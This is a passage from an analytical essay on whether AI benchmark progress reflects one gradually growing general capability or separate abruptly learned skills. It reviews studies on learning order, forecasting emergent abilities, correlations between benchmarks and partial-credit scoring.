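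Smoothness is therefore weak evidence of one gradually growing ability, and it becomes weaker as the number of benchmarks grows. About three in ten of the records made from 40 unrelated jumps over five years counted as smooth. Suppose one gradual ability would produce a smooth record nine times in ten. Someone who thought one ability and many unrelated jumps were equally likely should then be 75% confident in one ability after seeing a smooth record. With 100 benchmarks, about four in five such records are smooth, so the same person should be only 53% confident.

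A third account mixes the two:

log-odds of the score = a(C + u − D)

As before, C is general capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its slope. The new term, u, is a model's extra strength or weakness on that benchmark. In the one-ability account, u is always zero. In the separate-skills account, C never changes and all progress comes from jumps in u. In the mixed account, both change, and the question is how much of the difference between models comes from each.

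| Test | One gradual ability | Separate abrupt skills |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Every developer's models master benchmarks in the same order | Developers' orders are unrelated |
| Forecasting | Scores on other benchmarks show when a new one will start to rise | Scores on other benchmarks don't help |
| Shared variation | Among models released together, those ahead on one benchmark are ahead on the rest | Among such models, scores on different benchmarks are unrelated |
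| Partial credit | Partial-credit scores climb before full-credit scores do | Partial-credit scores stay flat and then jump |

The mixed account predicts results in between, with most benchmarks following general capability and a few departing from it by a wide margin.

### The order in which models master tasks

If the mixed account is right, the order in which models master benchmarks should differ between developers mainly for benchmarks of similar difficulty. Suppose a model's strength on each benchmark is typically 5 ECI points above or below its general ability, and that these deviations are unrelated across benchmarks. If two benchmarks are 5 points apart in difficulty, a developer's models will master the harder one first about 24% of the time. This falls to 8% at a gap of 10 points and 0.2% at 20 points.

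The most detailed test of the order in which models learn tasks comes from Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* They tested openly available models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 20 saved copies of each from the first trillion tokens of training. Of their 91 tasks, 53 were simple, such as copying a word or naming a country's capital, and 38 combined simple tasks, such as translating a word and then reversing its letters. They counted a task as learned at the first saved copy whose accuracy on it passed a fixed threshold.

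Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders in which they learned tasks averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Models generally learned copying first, then simple changes to a word, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. They learned multi-step arithmetic late. The orders were similar even when the training data differed, with a correlation of 0.87 between Amber, which learned mostly from ordinary language, and Crystal, whose data leaned towards code.

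The agreement depends on how one defines learning. When Liu and colleagues used a relative threshold, such as a set fraction of a model's own best score, the correlations dropped substantially. They suggest that relative thresholds mislead because a weak model can pass one without being able to do the task. For example, a model that never scores above 10% reaches half of its best score at 5%. This is a reasonable defence of the fixed threshold, but the finding would be stronger if it held under both definitions. The method also ranks all the tasks a model never learned as tied for last, so part of the agreement comes from which tasks are too hard for small models.

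A shared order is evidence against skills arriving at random, but separate skills can also arrive in a shared order. In the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, networks learn separate skills in order of how often the training text requires them. Two developers' models trained on similar text would then learn skills in a similar order, even without any general ability. Skills that depend on each other would also produce a shared order. Liu and colleagues found some evidence of such dependence. In 54 of 76 comparisons, the chained task appeared no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 it appeared before one part, and in three before both.

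Research on image classifiers also suggests that the order comes partly from the data. *Let's Agree to Agree* (Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall, 2019) found that networks of different designs learn the same images first, and the more powerful ones then learn more. The researchers could make this pattern disappear by using artificial data, and they found that other learning methods may follow a different order. A common order may therefore show that developers use similar methods on similar data.

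Results on exam questions fit the mixed account. *GAOKAO-Eval* (2024), which tests language models on China's university entrance exam, reports that some types of question are consistently harder across models. But models' scores vary widely among questions of similar difficulty, and they don't show the steady fall on harder questions that we would expect from a single ability.

None of these studies ranks the benchmarks in the ECI by when frontier models mastered them. This is difficult to do with existing scores, because testers rarely run models from 2023 on a benchmark written in 2025. The order of mastery in those scores therefore partly reflects the order in which the benchmarks came out. A fair test would run old and new models from several developers on one fixed set of benchmarks. Known differences between developers, such as Claude's advantage in programming, suggest that some benchmarks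 would switch order from one developer to another, mostly those close in difficulty.

### Forecasting a rise before it happens

A successful forecast of the composite is poor evidence that the tasks reflect one ability, because an average is easier to forecast than its parts even when the parts are unrelated. Suppose forecasts for 19 tasks are each typically wrong by 20 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the typical error for the average is 20/√19, or 4.6 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1, it is 7.7 points. We need forecasts for single tasks to test whether they reflect one ability.

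In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023), Ye, Fu and colleagues collected 56,143 results on BIG-bench from 51 models in six families. They trained a small neural network to predict each score from the model's family and size, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt. Its predictions for randomly withheld results accounted for more than 95% of the variation in those scores, with a typical error below 5 percentage points.

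Withholding results at random makes the test easy, because the network can predict a model's score with two worked examples from its scores with one and three. In a harder version, Ye and colleagues withheld every result for certain model families on certain tasks, and the share of variation the network explained fell to 86%. That is still high, so results from other families on the same task are informative.

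In the random test, the network predicted performance on Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities almost as well as on the other tasks, accounting for 94% of the variation on the listed tasks and 95% on the rest. One of the most predictable tasks was a modified form of arithmetic on which scores rise suddenly. Ye and colleagues suspect that the network's training data already included this rise in similar experiments. If so, a jump in one model family helps to predict the same jump in another, as a shared order would imply, but this doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the first jump.

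*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) came closer to a real forecast. It reduced the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks to three components, which are weighted sums of the scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible. The first component, roughly an average of all eight benchmarks, captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the three together captured about 97%.

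Their method makes two assumptions:

S ≈ θ × log(training computation) + ν

log-odds of the score on another task ≈ β·S + α

S holds a model's three component scores. The numbers θ and ν differ between model families, so one family can gain more capability than another from the same computation. The weights β set how much each component matters for the task, and α reflects how hard the task is. Because the second equation uses only S, researchers can combine models from many families and get far more points on the curve than one family provides.

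Ruan and colleagues fitted the equations to the 47 models trained with no more computation than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, then predicted the scores of the 30 larger ones. They tried four tasks from the list of emergent abilities: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words, and answering questions in Persian. For the two arithmetic tasks, they had to lower the computation limit to a quarter of its original value, because too many of the smaller models were already near-perfect. Scores on all four tasks followed smooth S-shaped curves, and the researchers could often predict where a curve would steepen from models that scored only slightly above chance. Forecasts based on training computation alone were much worse.

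They also published their fitted equations in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The forecasts for the four tasks held up. In a separate test, they fitted a curve using only weaker models and used it to predict how GPT-4 would perform on two collections of tasks in which a model acts over many steps.

This is the best evidence here that sudden rises follow from abilities that other benchmarks also measure. It supports a few shared abilities rather than exactly one, since the method uses three components and weights them differently for each task. The forecast is also conditional, because predicting a new model's score on the harder task requires its scores on the standard benchmarks. Forecasting the date therefore also requires forecasting S.

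A good forecast of capability can give a bad forecast of the next model's score and still correctly predict the year in which scores on the benchmark will rise. With the rough slope of 0.6 estimated earlier for ARC-AGI-2, an error of 4 ECI points changes an expected score of 50% to 8% or 92%. If capability grows by 14 ECI points a year, the same error moves the date of the rise by only three and a half months.

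Some tasks depart much further from the forecast. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested several forecasting methods on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a harder subset of BIG-bench. He fitted each method to the lowest 80% of scores on a task and used it to predict the highest 20%. He measured errors in squared log-odds, so an average of 1 corresponds to a typical error of about one unit of log-odds. A method based on model size alone, which Owen proposed in 2024, had an average error of 3.56. The average was 1.47 for Ruan and colleagues' method and 1.16 for Kearns's own, though the difference between those two could be due to chance.

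These averages hide large differences between tasks. With the method of Ruan and colleagues, the typical error was 0.3 units on a task about reading a table of penguins and 3.2 units on one called temporal sequences. If the forecast were 50%, errors of those sizes could put the real scores at 58% and 96%. Two of the 19 tasks contributed 56% of the total squared error. We would expect this under the mixed account, in which most tasks follow the general level and a few depend heavily on something else.

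Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how task scores depend on a model's prediction error. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks, or 39%. As models improved, scores on the other tasks fell, changed direction, showed no trend, varied too much to interpret, or rose suddenly.

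The 39% figure counts breakthroughs as failures because a straight-line forecast misses them. If there is one gradually growing ability, some tasks should show a steep S-shaped rise, so breakthroughs are not evidence against it. Tasks on which better models do no better, or do worse, are harder to explain this way, but some of these results reflect the test conditions. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies' results on ten shared tasks and highlighted three whose trends differed. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in one study and followed a clean trend in the other, and the two studies used different numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study's models were too similar in prediction error to show a trend.

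Training data also matter. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports research showing that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities when their prediction error is the same, whatever their size or design. This does not hold for models trained on different data. Lourie and colleagues describe models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama, that did equally well on one task at a given prediction error, while the RedPajama models did better on another. When the researchers measured prediction error on computer code instead of web text, the C4 models did better on both tasks. So one number may be enough to describe models trained on the same data, but differences in data give models separate strengths. Frontier developers keep their data secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a new model's jump on one benchmark comes from changes in training data.

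The forecasting studies are evidence against the view that skills are entirely separate. They don't show that a composite can predict rises at the frontier in advance, because none of them forecast the date of a rise on a benchmark like FrontierMath Tier 4 before it began.

### Variation that benchmarks share

A single capability score reproduces most benchmark results fairly well. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, its predictions account for an average of 71% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.71) on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures measure how well one number summarises scores already used in the fit, and forecasts of new scores could be worse.

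METR's time horizons are a better test because they were not used to fit the capability scores. The scores predicted the logarithms of the horizons with an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond alone. The median R² for single benchmarks was 0.62, across the 18 that shared enough models with METR's data. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning it predicted worse than giving every model the average horizon, even though METR's tasks include a lot of software work. Six benchmarks had a higher R² than the capability scores, but each shared at most 13 models with METR, and a high R² is easy to get with so few.

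We would expect the composite to have this advantage if each benchmark measured a shared ability plus something specific to that benchmark, since combining benchmarks averages out the specific parts. But both results have another explanation. Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both grow with age. Benchmark scores may likewise be correlated because newer and larger models are better at nearly everything.

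Suppose two skills each improve by 14 points a year, and each model also varies around both trends by about 5 points. The variation in one skill is unrelated to the variation in the other. For models released evenly over a period of T years, the trend contributes a variance of (14T)²/12 to each skill, so the correlation between the two is:

correlation = [(14T)² / 12] / [(14T)² / 12 + 5²]

| Period over which the models came out | Correlation between the two skills |
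|---|---|
| Four years | 0.91 |
| One year | 0.40 |
| Three months | 0.04 |

Over four years the two skills seem almost identical, but a model that is unusually good at one is no more likely to be good at the second. A high correlation across many years of models is therefore consistent with either account.

Kearns controlled for this in the BIG-Bench Hard tasks by removing the part of each score that model size predicts. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. A few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated, but most of the shared variation remained. Size is an incomplete control, though. It accounted for 12% to 52% of the variation in scores on individual tasks, and two models of the same size may differ greatly in training data, computation and method. Some of the remaining correlation may come from those differences.

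Kearns also argued that the dominant general factor in earlier studies is partly a stand-in for model size. In his data, a standard linear analysis gave one factor that accounted for 72% of the variation shared by the tasks. With logistic curves and model size included, there were two large factors, at 41% and 36%, but logistic curves without model size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%. The switch to logistic curves therefore seems to have split the dominant factor, and controlling for size had little effect. How much of the variation appears to come from one ability can depend on the curve assumed to relate ability to scores.

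Adjusting for release date is the more direct control. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) analysed 421 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. The first of three factors, the general factor, accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. Adjusting for date lowered the factor's share by 14.9 points, to about 60%, so the trend over time inflates the general factor but doesn't account for all of it. Both percentages exclude variation specific to a single benchmark, so the general factor explains less than 60% of all the differences between models that remain after the adjustment.

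The same study also tested whether several factors predict scores on a withheld economic benchmark better than one general index does. The factors predicted better with linear methods, which fitted best, but the index predicted better with methods based on decision trees. So even with the same data, whether one number is enough depends on the prediction method.

The cleanest comparison would use models released around the same time. Researchers could group models by quarter, subtract the quarter's average on each benchmark from its models' scores, and measure the remaining correlations between benchmarks. With 15 models in a quarter, chance alone would produce correlations of about 0.27 in either direction, so they would need to pool several quarters. They would also need to compare models with similar training computation, because companies often release a large model and a small one in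 the same month.

A low correlation in such a test would not rule out a general ability, because leading models released around the same time may differ too little in that ability for the difference to stand out from their specific strengths and from noise. A high correlation would not prove that a general ability exists either, since a developer may have trained a model on several unrelated skills before releasing it.

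The studies above compare finished models, so they cannot settle that last point. Settling it would take an experiment in which researchers train copies of a model on one skill and then test them on benchmarks for other skills. If the gains spread widely, the skills share something that training can improve. If only the targeted benchmark improves, the correlation across finished models reflects what developers chose to train.

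### Partial credit before the visible rise

If one ability grows gradually, a scoring rule that gives partial credit should show progress while the share of perfect answers is still near zero. This progress could appear long before models can reliably complete the whole task. With a slope of 0.3 for each step, the success rate on a 50-step task reaches 50% about 14 ECI points after the success rate on a single step does. At the ECI frontier's usual pace, that gap is about a year.

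Partial progress gave advance warning of full success in AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, where Claude Opus 4.6 was completing half of the steps on average before any model finished the attack. Schaeffer and colleagues' rescored arithmetic results show the same pattern on a smaller scale.

Other results show that partial credit does not always help. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, training runs still split into successes and failures under softer scoring. *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes that carefully chosen scoring rules reduce irregular trends but do not eliminate them, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) concludes that extrapolating task performance remains hard even with such rules. These two conclusions are not independent, because both summarise earlier research and rely on some of the same studies.

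A smooth partial-credit score could also be the sum of many small skills that a model learned abruptly, as in the quantization model. And a model can be learning while its score stays flat, because some partial learning earns no credit, as in the parity tasks.

A fair test would give forecasters the partial-credit scores of weaker models and hide the stronger models' results. If they predicted the stronger models' gains better than forecasters who saw only full-credit scores, that would show that partial credit is useful as a warning. Running this test on FrontierMath would first require grading the intermediate steps, because only final answers are scored. Until researchers run such tests on recent benchmarks, the evidence for a gradual build-up comes mostly from older models and simple tasks.

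The case for one gradually growing ability is weakest on whether the growth is gradual. The evidence on order, forecasting and date-adjusted correlations favours the mixed account, in which a substantial part of capability is shared between benchmarks and the rest is specific to particular skills. But the shared part could still grow in jumps. If a new training method suddenly improved every model that used it, developers' models would still master benchmarks in a similar order, and scores on one benchmark would still help to predict scores on another.
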